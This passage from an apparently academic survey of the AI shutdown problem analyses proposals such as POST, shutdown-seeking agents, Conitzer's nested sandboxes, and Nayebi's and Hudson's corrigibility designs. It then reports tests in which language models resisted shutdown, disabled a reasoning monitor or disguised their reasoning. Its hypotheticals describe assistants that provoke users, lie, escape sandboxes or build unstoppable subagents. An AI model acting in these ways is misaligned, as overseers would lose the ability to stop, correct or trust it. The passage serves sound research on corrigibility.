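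Both points require an agent that cares about people, and Thornley proposes POST for agents that may not. Thorstad replies that this lack of concern needs its own defence, because the difficulty of building an agent that always does what we want doesn't imply that the agent would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat the theorem alone as evidence that catastrophic resistance is likely, but it is a weaker objection to POST as a failsafe, since people install failsafes for cases they hope won't happen.

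Thorstad's model also begins with the request, whereas the clinging assistant acts earlier, to prevent the request. An assistant that wanted to know its users' wishes would have a reason not to prevent it, but that again assumes the assistant cares about those wishes.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad's other objection is that a neutral agent gives up too much. In his example grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button. Suppose it can reach one coin in the short run. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a fully neutral one presses it half the time:

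| Coins available in the long run | Ordinary agent | Neutral agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 |

Both agents have a usefulness score of 1 in every row because the score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. The loss has no upper limit, though with two lengths a fully neutral agent always gets at least half the coins. With ten equally likely lengths, if only the longest offers many coins, the agent could get little more than a tenth of the coins.

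Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had discussed a similar case in 2025, in which a driver refuses to pay $10 to protect a parked car because the money would be wasted whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver is mistaken because he would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of bad reasoning but not the complaint about losses to the people who want the coins, because they do care how long the agent runs.

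Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They chose it because an agent that scored well on total coins would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that a neutral agent would be useful in the real world, where it would work towards its goals as if its chances of shutdown were fixed, rather than choosing at random how long to run.

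That removes the randomness, but the agent still collects fewer coins on average than it could. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run and 100 in a long one, and a small detour to the delay button raises the chance of the long run from 10% to 90%. A neutral agent won't make the detour, so it averages 10.9 coins instead of about 90.

How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If users can let the agent carry on, they can choose the long run themselves, and a stop button is meant to keep that choice with people. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent has to keep itself running, like a robot that must walk to its charger. Designers could train the robot not to treat a flat battery as a shutdown, but they would have to decide, for every way the robot can stop, whether it counts as a shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents trained for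 Neutrality+ perform well across all run lengths taken together.

### Verdict on the eight failures

These verdicts apply to an agent that satisfies POST and Neutrality exactly, which the trained models do not.

| Failure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Excluded in part | The agent will not pay to defeat a button that stops it automatically. It may ignore a request that it has to carry out itself. |
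| Blocked request | Excluded in part | The agent will not block requests at a cost, but may do so if this is free or helps with its task. |
| Misled overseer | Excluded in part | The agent will not pay to deceive people about shutdown. It may tell lies that are free or useful, and need not volunteer information. |
| Self-caused shutdown | Excluded in part | The agent will not pay to bring about its own shutdown, but may do so for free or as a side effect. |
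| Surviving subagents | Permitted | If making a subagent stoppable costs anything and brings no other benefit, the agent will not do it. |
| Neglected switch | Permitted | The agent will not pay for a repair that only makes early shutdown more likely. |
| Costly shutdown | Excluded in part | The agent will not pay to make itself indispensable, but may become so through its work. |
| Useless agent | Excluded in part | The agent must have preferences among runs of the same length, but they need not be the user's, and it may forgo large gains from running longer. |

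## Whether an agent may bring about its own shutdown

A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid or cause its own shutdown. The 2015 paper also treats both behaviors as faults, and its desideratum 3 forbids any incentive for an agent to cause its own shutdown. Later authors disagree about whether to keep this ban. Thornley includes it in his three requirements, and Hudson lists it among the desiderata that a newer design satisfies. Thorstad leaves it out. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building agents whose only goal is to shut down.

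### The argument for the ban

The argument for the ban is that an agent that wants to be switched off but can't reach its button may do harm to make people press it, as Soares and colleagues warned. Whether it does so depends on its other options, since it has no need to hurt anyone if people would switch it off on request.

Soares and colleagues recognised that some acts make the shutdown button more likely to be pressed without being manipulative, but desideratum 3 makes no exception for them. Their informal list requires an agent to report broken safety measures, and programmers who learn that the button has become unreliable may well switch the system off to repair it. An agent can meet both this requirement and desideratum 3 only if it has some reason to report the fault other than getting itself switched off.

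### Agents whose only goal is shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson's agent has a single final goal, its own shutdown. It works in what they call an "unfriendly environment", which keeps it from shutting down until it either does enough useful work or develops a dangerous capability. Designers worried about hacking, for example, can lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. If the agent can't hack, it has to earn access by doing tasks for people. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and shut itself down instead of attacking anything else.

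Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computer use below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. But they acknowledge that the agent might learn to value the button itself, and disconnect it so that it can keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an agent learns to value the steps that lead to shutdown and stays on so that it can keep taking them.

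Goldstein and Robinson also expect an agent that seeks its own shutdown to stop once it succeeds. An agent that has to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite sure that it has, so it always has a reason to recount them or make more. An agent that has shut down can't take any further action. But if it fears that people will block any second attempt at shutdown, it might try to disempower them before its first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that simply attempting shutdown would be more reliable, because people might notice a bid for power and stop it.

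They think perhaps the largest benefit is that the shutdown goal works as a tripwire, shutting down an agent that becomes dangerous even if nobody is monitoring it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Vincent Conitzer develops this into a design with two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and an agent that escapes it finds a shutdown button. An agent that can't escape it works on a secondary goal, such as being helpful. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible.

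Conitzer sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous agent this way, given four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous set of capabilities, some weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test an agent between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That agent leaves the sandbox and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger agents.

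He considers these assumptions strong. The fourth is about how people will act, and they may prefer to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent.

### The reply to the manipulation argument

Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent whose goal is to be shut down has a motive to manipulate people into switching it off. They see this as a problem with the environment that designers can correct after a failure. If an agent meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers lose little and can change the next version.

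One change *Shutdown-Seeking AI* suggests is a "slow shutdown" for agents that misbehave. People immediately cut the agent's computing power so far that it can't hurry the process, but they don't switch it off completely. The agent then reaches the shutdown it wants sooner by doing its work than by misbehaving. The 2023 draft also suggested two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that the agent wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid, so that people could threaten a manipulative agent with the second.

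They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, and then deploying agents with other goals. Users of the deployed agents would not face this kind of manipulation, but they would lose the tripwire.

### When only people can press the button

Suppose the chat assistant's only goal is to be shut down, and only its user can switch it off. The user has promised to do so once the assistant has helped them finish a course. Shutdown today is worth 1 to the assistant, and each day of waiting reduces that value by a tenth, so finishing a course that takes T days is worth 0.9^T. If the assistant can get switched off today by insulting the user, it will do that instead of helping with the course.

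Now suppose the user answers deliberate provocation with a slow shutdown that never finishes, which is worth 0. The user sometimes mistakes provocation for a fault, however, and switches the assistant off in the ordinary way. If this happens with probability r, provocation is worth r, and the assistant works only if r is below 0.9^T:

| Length of the course | Value of finishing it | Share of provocations the user must recognise |
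|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.35 | 65% |
| 20 days | 0.12 | 88% |
| 30 days | 0.04 | 96% |

Longer tasks require a more reliable user. A more patient assistant would have less incentive to bring about its own shutdown, but patience weakens the tripwire. Conitzer wants shutdown to be quick because an agent that is willing to wait might first make major changes to the world to ensure that its plan succeeds.

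The animal pictures example also makes failure look less harmful than it may be. Suppose 80% of users would switch the assistant off if it insulted them, and 99% would if it deleted their files. An assistant that cares only about shutdown would then delete the files. A commenter on the 2023 draft made a similar objection, adding that for most of the hard tasks people want done, failing catastrophically is far easier than succeeding.

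The same commenter compared two AIs that make threats. One threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staples factory, and people can respond by switching it off, which it doesn't want. If a shutdown-seeking AI makes the same threat, switching it off gives it what it wants. Another commenter thought people should comply with any plausible threat from such an AI. That would prevent the harm, but the AI would then have no reason to do any work. To get work out of it, people have to refuse some of its demands, and refusing gives it a reason to carry out its threats.

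A slow shutdown helps only if the harm ends when the agent slows down. For example, the assistant could launch a helper program that deletes one file an hour until the assistant is completely off. The user would then have to lose the files or give the assistant what it wants.

Conitzer proposes making a harmless exit easier than manipulation. Designers could set puzzles about what other people are thinking and let the agent out of the inner sandbox if it solves them. They could also create a web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it, since an assistant skilled enough to talk a user into something dangerous could surely talk them into opening a link. This is a good answer to skilled manipulation if the designers have judged the difficulty of each exit correctly, which Conitzer warns they may not always do. But an agent needs no skill to provoke people by being unpleasant. The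 reply to the 2015 argument is therefore convincing if the agent can reach a harmless exit. Otherwise, safety depends on people recognising provocation almost every time.

### Comparison with utility indifference

Goldstein and Robinson concede that utility indifference does better than their own proposal on manipulation. They still prefer theirs because it seems easier to train an agent with a reward for shutting down than to give it the exact balance between normal goals and shutdown that indifference requires. But in an unfriendly environment their proposal also needs a balance, because working has to remain a better way for the agent to get shut down than provocation.

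Their agent may also fail to be corrigible in the 2015 sense. People can stop it, but it has a reason to resist if they try to replace its shutdown goal, because it is less likely to shut down without that goal.

"Shutdown-Seeking AI" predicts that the agent will build subagents that also seek shutdown, because a badly designed AI poses the same risks to the agent as to people. This reason is weak for an agent that is about to shut down, because what its subagents do afterward doesn't matter to it.

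### Thorstad's requirements

Thorstad changes the shutdown problem in a different way. He asks for an agent that meets three requirements:

- **SHT-1:** It shuts down in circumstances C when someone requests it.
- **SHT-2:** It does not try to prevent shutdown requests in circumstances C.
- **SHT-3:** It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

C stands for whatever circumstances make this behaviour desirable. In the version Thorstad uses to examine arguments about existential risk, C covers situations where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Outside C, the agent may ignore or block shutdown requests. That suits his purpose, but the designer of a chat assistant would want a much broader C. An agent that can't tell whether it is in C has to obey in all circumstances to be sure of meeting the requirements.

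He drops the ban because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown is undesirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The ban would also stop an agent from pressing its own button after someone has asked it to shut down, even though doing so only helps carry out the request.

However, this justifies only an exception to the ban, whereas Thorstad removes the ban altogether. The shutdown-seeking assistant that insults its users meets all three of his requirements, because it obeys requests, never prevents them and pursues its goal competently. Of the eight failures, SHT-1 covers ignored requests within C, and SHT-2 covers blocked requests within C and lies told to prevent a request. SHT-3 covers the useless agent, but usefulness is judged only by the agent's own goals. The requirements do not mention subagents, a neglected switch or the losses shutdown may cause.

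### Four ways to cause a shutdown

Suppose the chat assistant discovers that a fault makes it give users the wrong doses of their medicine. It could switch itself off, ask the user to stop it, or just report the fault and leave the decision to the user. It could also become so unpleasant that the user stops it. Desideratum 3 treats all of these as causing shutdown if the assistant does them for that purpose, but the arguments on each side do not:

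| Act | Soares and colleagues | Goldstein and Robinson | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | Need to forbid it to keep the agent working | Need to allow it, since the tripwire depends on it | Has no need to forbid it |
| Asking to be stopped | Have no need to forbid it, if people can freely refuse | Can allow it, if people can freely refuse | Needs to allow it before a catastrophe |
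| Reporting facts | Need to allow it, at least for broken safety measures | Can allow it | Needs to allow it before a catastrophe |
| Provoking a request through harm | Need to forbid it | Need to prevent it through the environment | Could forbid it without giving up his reason |

Reporting tells the user about an existing reason to stop the agent, whereas provocation creates a new reason. A false alarm should be classed with provocation, because it makes the user believe in a reason that doesn't exist. A narrower ban could therefore forbid an agent only from harming or deceiving people to get itself shut down.

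The shutdown diagram suggests a way to formalise the part about harm. Let d be the agent's first act and d₀ a harmless default, and require

E[U | do(H = 1), d] ≥ E[U | do(H = 1), d₀]

The test sets the request to "continue", so an act gets no credit for getting the agent stopped. An honest warning that leaves the user no worse off passes, while insults and deleted files fail. A false alarm may do no harm unless the user acts on it, so it can also pass, and deception therefore needs a separate rule. Carey and Everitt's definition has no such test and limits provocation only through its caution condition, which constrains only an average.

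Thorstad could accept the narrower ban, since an agent facing catastrophe could still ask to be stopped and explain why. Goldstein and Robinson could accept it too, since their slow shutdown is already meant to discourage provocation. Soares and colleagues would probably object that the ban restrains an agent without removing its motive, the same objection they made to penalties for deception.

Their objection has less force against an agent that wants to stop only because carrying on would hurt people, since it will usually have no reason to hurt them to get itself shut down. But if users ignore its warnings and its mistakes are about to do them 100 units of harm, provoking them into shutting it down may look worthwhile even if the provocation does 1 unit of harm. Letting the agent switch itself off removes that incentive, provided that nobody depends on it too heavily. Conitzer describes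 an AI that takes so long to find a way to shut itself down that people have come to rely on it, perhaps for their survival, by the time it does. An agent that is allowed to shut itself down therefore also needs to make sure that doing so is harmless.

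## Ranked objectives and goals that accept updates

Two 2025 proposals keep all five of the 2015 desiderata, including the ban on the agent causing its own shutdown, and try to build an agent that meets them. Nayebi gives the agent several objectives, ranked with safety above the task. Hudson changes how the agent values its actions, so that it loses nothing by letting people replace its goal or switch it off.

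### The case against a single reward

Nayebi starts from a no-go result. It states that no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five desiderata in every environment with these features:

- The agent can switch itself off, which earns it 0 from then on.
- It can rewrite its reward. It then receives a constant r̄ at every step, more than twice the most it could otherwise earn.
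- Some states are catastrophic for people but still bring the agent a positive reward.

The proof has three parts. An agent that expects a positive reward from carrying on will not switch itself off. An agent that can rewrite its reward will do so, because r̄/(1 − γ) is more than it could earn any other way. And if a catastrophe is the only way to reach a state worth r̄/2 per step, the agent will cause it.

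The last two parts depend entirely on how much reward the agent is assumed to get from rewriting. With γ = 0.9 and ordinary rewards of at most 1 per step, an agent can receive a discounted total of at most 10 without rewriting its reward, while a rewritten reward of 2.1 per step totals 21. If rewriting brought only 0.5 per step, the total would be 5, and an agent that already received 1 per step would leave its reward alone. The rewritten reward matters only to an agent that cares about the reward signal it will receive. A paperclip maximiser that judges the future by its present goal gains nothing from rewriting its counter.

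The first part does not need this payoff, but it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A designer could make ordinary rewards negative after a shutdown request, so that switching off became the best option, but the agent would then have a reason to prevent the request. Soares and colleagues had already identified this problem.

### Five objectives in order

Nayebi's agent plays a version of the off-switch game in which it can also send messages, and in which the agent and the human each see only part of the situation. As before, it can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. It has five objectives, with the most important first:

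| Objective | Score | 2015 desideratum |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 1 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the probability that the off switch works | 2 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | Supports 3 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of side goals chosen by the designers | 3 |
| Task | An ordinary reward between −B and B | 5 |

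Desideratum 4 becomes relevant when the game has many rounds. Any new agent that the first agent creates must then inherit the same five objectives.

Nayebi paraphrases the five formal desiderata and calls them "Soares' criteria". But the truthfulness objective is closer to the general ban on deception in the informal list. Nayebi places truthfulness under desideratum 3 because an honest agent cannot use false reasons to persuade people to press the button.

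The design omits the informal duty to repair broken safety measures, and it discourages such repairs. The switch-access score penalises any change in the switch, so an agent loses points for repairing a corroded wire just as it would for cutting a sound one.

### Weights in place of ranks

A strict ranking of objectives is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent with such a ranking would never give up any of a higher objective for a lower one. Lexicographic preferences generally need non-Archimedean utilities, in which one good can be worth more than any finite amount of another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for such utilities.

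Nayebi instead adds the five scores together with weights α₁ to α₅, in decreasing order, that satisfy three conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the smallest impact penalty above zero. A weighted sum can imitate a ranking because the task reward has a limit and violations have a minimum penalty. For example, if B = 1 and c = 0.01, the weights 2,000, 1,200, 1,100, 1,000 and 1 are sufficient. If impacts could be arbitrarily small, no finite weights would be enough.

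The weighted sum is still a single reward, so the argument about rewriting applies to it too. The agent is protected only if its designers can hard-wire the objectives, as Nayebi proposes. Nayebi's revised version, published in February 2026, adds a side goal that penalises the agent for changing its objectives or getting people to change them.

### What the ranking guarantees

Nayebi proves that the best policy in the one-round game always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages and has the least possible impact. The policy maximises the task reward within those limits. This result holds however irrational the human is, whereas an agent that learns human values stops deferring once people make mistakes too often. *The Oversight Game* (2025) likewise describes the framework as an alternative that does not need the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences.

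True messages can still mislead by omitting something crucial. Nayebi acknowledges this and relies on the low-impact objective to limit the damage. Among the true messages with the least impact, the agent sends the one with the highest expected task reward. If the chat assistant's task reward counts minutes of conversation, and no side goal covers the user's knowledge, the assistant will hide how long they have been talking.

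The low-impact objective can also reward the assistant for getting itself stopped. Nayebi's proof assumes that some true message always leads to zero impact. Suppose instead that continuing the conversation changes the side goals by 0.1 on average and stopping changes nothing. With the weights above, continuing lowers the assistant's score by 100 points, while the task reward can make a difference of at most 2. The assistant will then pick whichever true message is most likely to make the user stop it.

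### Errors and many rounds

Designers would have to train a system to estimate these scores, and the estimates would contain errors. Nayebi shows that the probability of an unapproved action, a lie or an avoidable impact is at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The term ε_ctrl measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and ε_model is the largest error in its estimate of the weighted sum. The Δs are the margins by which the weights meet the three conditions. For the weights above, they are 798, 1,198 and 8, so the second bracket is about 0.127. If the agent plans perfectly and its largest estimation error is 0.1, the bound is about 5%.

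Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in a sum that runs into the thousands would require every score to be accurate to about 0.00002. Larger weights hardly help, because they magnify the errors along with the margins. The theorem limits the worst error in any situation, whereas the abstract refers to mean-squared error. A system can be accurate on average and still make rare, large errors.

Over many rounds, the agent might break a rule now to earn more later. To prevent this, the proof requires each margin Δ to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible one-round reward, where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for discount factors of up to a third in the best case. But the largest reward includes all four safety weights, which total more than 4.5α₄, while Δ₃ is less than α₄. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 0.1, which means a reward one round later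 counts for less than a tenth as much. Nayebi suggests capping the rewards of more patient agents, but a cap on the whole reward would shrink the margins too.

Two other results for many rounds guarantee very little. One limits the probability that people gradually lose control, but after 100 rounds the limit is no lower than 99.5%. The other guarantees that people benefit overall, but only if there is no error and every safe round is worth at least B, the most that any round can be worth.

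Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the objectives. No program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break the rules, because such a program could also determine whether any given program ever halts, which is impossible. A tester can instead run simulations over a limited number of steps. The definition of safety requires a violation rate of zero, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate is below a quarter.

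The paper contains no experiments. Nayebi notes that current measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but not yet for agents that run for hours, and that designers would have to tune the weights by hand. In the first version, Nayebi presented the design as the "first implementable framework for corrigibility". The abstract now presents it as a complete formal solution "in the off-switch game", which better describes what the proofs cover.

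### Hudson's transformation

Hudson avoids the trouble with future rewards by building an agent that cares only about its immediate reward. That reward is itself a prediction of how well the original goal would go, so the agent still acts sensibly over the long term. An "update" here means any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown. The transformation has five steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates. Every action now comes in two versions, one that accepts any update that arrives and one that refuses it.
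2. For each action, predict the total reward under the original goal if the agent refused and went on pursuing that goal.
3. Make this prediction the reward for choosing the action, whichever version the agent chooses.
4. Add a small bonus δ for the version that accepts.
5. Pay the reward after the agent has chosen but before it acts.

In symbols, the new reward is

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [i = accept]

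where s is the current state, a is the action, i is the choice to accept or refuse, and the square bracket is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise.

The chat assistant with a payoff of 10 for shutting down shows the effect. With δ = 1, its choices are worth:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain opening, refuse | 60 | 60 |
| Plain opening, accept | 35 | 61 |
| Clinging opening, refuse | 55 | 55 |
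| Clinging opening, accept | 50.5 | 56 |

With its original goal, the assistant opens plainly and ignores any request to stop. If the designers simply forbid refusal, it clings, taking five minutes to prevent the request. With the transformed goal, it opens plainly and accepts the request. It doesn't cling because its calculation assumes it would refuse the request anyway, so preventing it would waste five minutes.

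Any positive δ gives the same result, so the designers don't have to match a payoff to the value of continuing. The assistant gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it has no reason to provoke a request. It also gains nothing from building an arm that ties the button to a coin toss, because it values the arm as though it would refuse the shutdown.

### What counts as corrigible

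Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if the goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. The transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until someone requests an update, the agent achieves its original goal as well as it did before the transformation, and no other corrigible goal would make it do better. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agents, this agent can model its own goal and people's power to change it as part of the world.

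Designated channels also avoid one drawback of neutrality. A flat battery is not an update, so a robot with a transformed goal will still walk to its charger. But it may also resist someone who pulls its plug if the plug isn't a designated channel. In an earlier forum post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson accepts this trade-off and suggests having many channels, such as several buttons, a code phrase and a switch that stops the agent if anyone disrupts the others.

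An agent may still prevent updates when doing so is useful to it or has no downside. For example, the chat assistant will still choose the flattering opening. Hudson concedes that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting a channel always has a downside for the agent.

### Subagents and manipulation

Hudson also lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of its subagents, which removes its reason to avoid building correctable ones. The designers then give every action that creates an uncorrectable agent a penalty larger than the range of the original values. If those values run from 0 to 60, a penalty of 61 is enough. An unstoppable helper that saves the chat assistant a minute is then worth 60 − 61 = −1, and a stoppable one is worth 59. This is effectively a ranked objective, because no gain on the task can make up for the penalty.

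The designers need to know which actions to penalise. Hudson suggests that, for now, they could list actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. This list would miss the assistant's helper, which is an ordinary program. Hudson also argues that nobody can list every way of blocking a shutdown signal, and the same is probably true of ways to create an unstoppable agent.

The paper mainly discusses manipulation within the agent. In a trained system, the agent has a critic, which predicts rewards, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic might steer the actor towards actions whose results are easy to predict, and Hudson proposes to prevent this by having two critics compete. The actor might tamper with the critic or with its own goal, but it receives its reward before it acts, so tampering can't raise that reward. These measures don't stop the agent from lying to people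 when lying serves its original goal.

### Experiments

Hudson first tested the method in a grid where two tiles on the way to a goal each shut the agent down 90% of the time. Only one tile was a designated shutdown channel. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown through that channel in about 90% of tests, which was nearly every time a signal came. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10%. Those that could not refuse shutdown usually learned to press a button that disabled the tile.

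In a second grid, agents collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to their goal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted at least 95% of the updates, while ordinary agents refused a similar share. Agents that could not refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit, so they picked fewer ripe ones.

The third test gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% of the time with the transformed goal. But Hudson applied the transformation only through the prompt, which told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop mostly shows that they followed an instruction.

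The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to 0.1%, although the prompt still included a statement that disguise could help. Nearly all the earlier attempts came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its goal.

### Objections and replies

A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* pointed out that the agent has to learn the consequences of refusing before it can learn to accept. This seems to require a lot of practice with an agent that is not yet corrigible, which may be feasible only in simulation. Hudson replied that developers could start with a model that already understands the world, and that any training of advanced agents carries such risks. Starting with such a model would reduce the practice needed, but developers would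 still have to build a real way to refuse and rely on the agent not to use it. If training leaves the agent with its original goal, it will refuse.

The commenter also doubted that trained models pursue reward at all. Hudson answered that an agent without goals has less reason to resist updates, and that the transformed reward always favours accepting them. This is a reasonable defence of the training signal, but the proofs about optimal agents don't apply to a model that doesn't pursue reward.

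In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MIRI researcher Max Harms raises a more general objection. He thinks any preferences about the world will become distorted as an AI improves itself, so the only safe design has no goal beyond deferring to its operators. Both proposals keep a task goal, and Hudson's depends on it more heavily because the original goal determines every action until an update arrives.

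### Obeying and accepting change

Suppose the chat assistant's designers realise that counting minutes was a mistake and want it to care about users' wellbeing instead. Hudson's assistant accepts the new goal, which is the purpose of the transformation. Under Nayebi's revised design, the assistant loses points if its actions lead people to change its objectives, so it could lose points for honestly reporting that the task reward is flawed. This fits badly with the informal 2015 list, which favours agents that assist such changes.

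Nayebi's design does better when nobody notices a problem in time, because the agent has to ask before it starts. According to *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, people could stop a corrigible paperclip maximiser partway through a takeover by saying "please stop", but someone would have to notice and say it. The drawback of Nayebi's design is that people must approve every action, and they may approve a bad one if the agent leaves something important out of its request. Few users would read the approval requests from a chat assistant that sends hundreds of messages a day.

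### Verdict on the eight failures

These verdicts assume exact scores, optimal agents and, for Hudson, the extension to subagents.

| Failure | Nayebi | Hudson | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored request | Excluded | Excluded in part | Nayebi's agent waits for an answer, which the model assumes takes effect. Hudson's accepts requests through designated channels only. |
| Blocked request | Excluded | Excluded in part | Nayebi's agent loses points for any interference with the switch. Hudson's may block requests if this is free or helps with its task. |
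| Misled overseer | Excluded in part | Excluded in part | Nayebi's agent may omit facts. Hudson's will not pay to mislead people about updates, but may lie for other reasons. |
| Self-caused shutdown | Excluded in part | Excluded in part | Nayebi's agent may use true messages to get itself stopped if this lowers its impact. Hudson's gains nothing from a shutdown but may cause one by accident. |
| Surviving subagents | Assumed away | Excluded in part | Nayebi requires new agents to inherit the objectives. Hudson penalises only the creations that designers have identified. |
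| Neglected switch | Permitted | Permitted | Nayebi's agent loses points for repairs. Hudson's gains nothing from them. |
| Costly shutdown | Excluded in part | Permitted | Nayebi's agent avoids becoming indispensable if the side goals cover this. Hudson's plans as though it will refuse to stop. |
| Useless agent | Excluded in part | Excluded | The low-impact objective may leave Nayebi's agent little to do. Hudson's does as well by its original goal as any corrigible agent can. |

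## What shutdown tests on language models measure

Since 2025, researchers have been directly testing how trained language models respond when told to stop, which proofs about ideal agents do not establish. Most of their results concern obedience, with little evidence about vigilance, caution or subagents.

### Unfinished maths problems

In a test published in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. As Thorstad describes it, they warned the models partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When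 the instructions added that they should comply even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above everything else.

The runs without an instruction to comply are poor evidence of disobedience. The models were given a task and warned that shutdown was coming, but they were not told to allow it, so it is unclear whether H was 0. The runs with an instruction are a fairer test, and Thorstad points out that the problem in those runs lies mostly with one of the thirteen models. He adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that one study of one task cannot support broad conclusions.

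In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a similar set-up to look for the cause of shutdown resistance. They counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if its next action was to ask for the next problem. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without an instruction about shutdown and 84% with one. Compliance rose to 100% when they rewrote the instruction to put shutdown above the task and explain how to comply, and it stayed there when they told the model that a newer one would replace it. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

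The investigators concluded that the models had resisted because they could not tell whether the task or the shutdown took priority. All three models also complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task. A commenter on the post preferred the explanation that the models recognise that staying on helps with their task but give more weight to explicit instructions. One investigator agreed that a model may avoid shutdown to finish its current task, but saw no evidence here of a general tendency to preserve itself.

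A model that misunderstood its instructions can still count as disobedient, because the formal condition makes no exception for misunderstanding. The result does depend on which behaviour the testers record. Schlatter and colleagues recorded whether the model kept working, which corresponds to S, so a model that tried to stay on and failed would pass. Google DeepMind recorded the model's next action, which corresponds to D2, so a model that explored its surroundings before complying would fail.

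### Shutdown requests in recorded work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. Their method turns any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a recording of the messages, commands and results from a task.
2. Cut it off at a chosen point.
3. Insert a shutdown request and give the history to the model under test.
4. Record whether the model stops, postpones, refuses or carries on with the task.

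The model can first check a digital signature to confirm that the shutdown request comes from its operator. Without this check, a model may ignore a request only because it suspects the request is fake, since agents often read text that outsiders could have planted.

The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 of tasks for a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, which makes 63,000 planned tests. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of replies that did not comply, and the second is the percentage that stopped:

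| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 / 97.4 | 11.7 / 73.9 | 6.1 / 89.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 / 87.6 | 8.5 / 71.5 | 1.7 / 97.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 / 96.3 | 3.9 / 94.1 | 1.8 / 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 / 99.2 | 1.1 / 98.8 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.4 / 99.4 | 0.0 / 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.3 / 99.7 | 0.0 / 98.0 |
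| Fable 5 | 0.1 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 93.9 | 0.0 / 99.9 |

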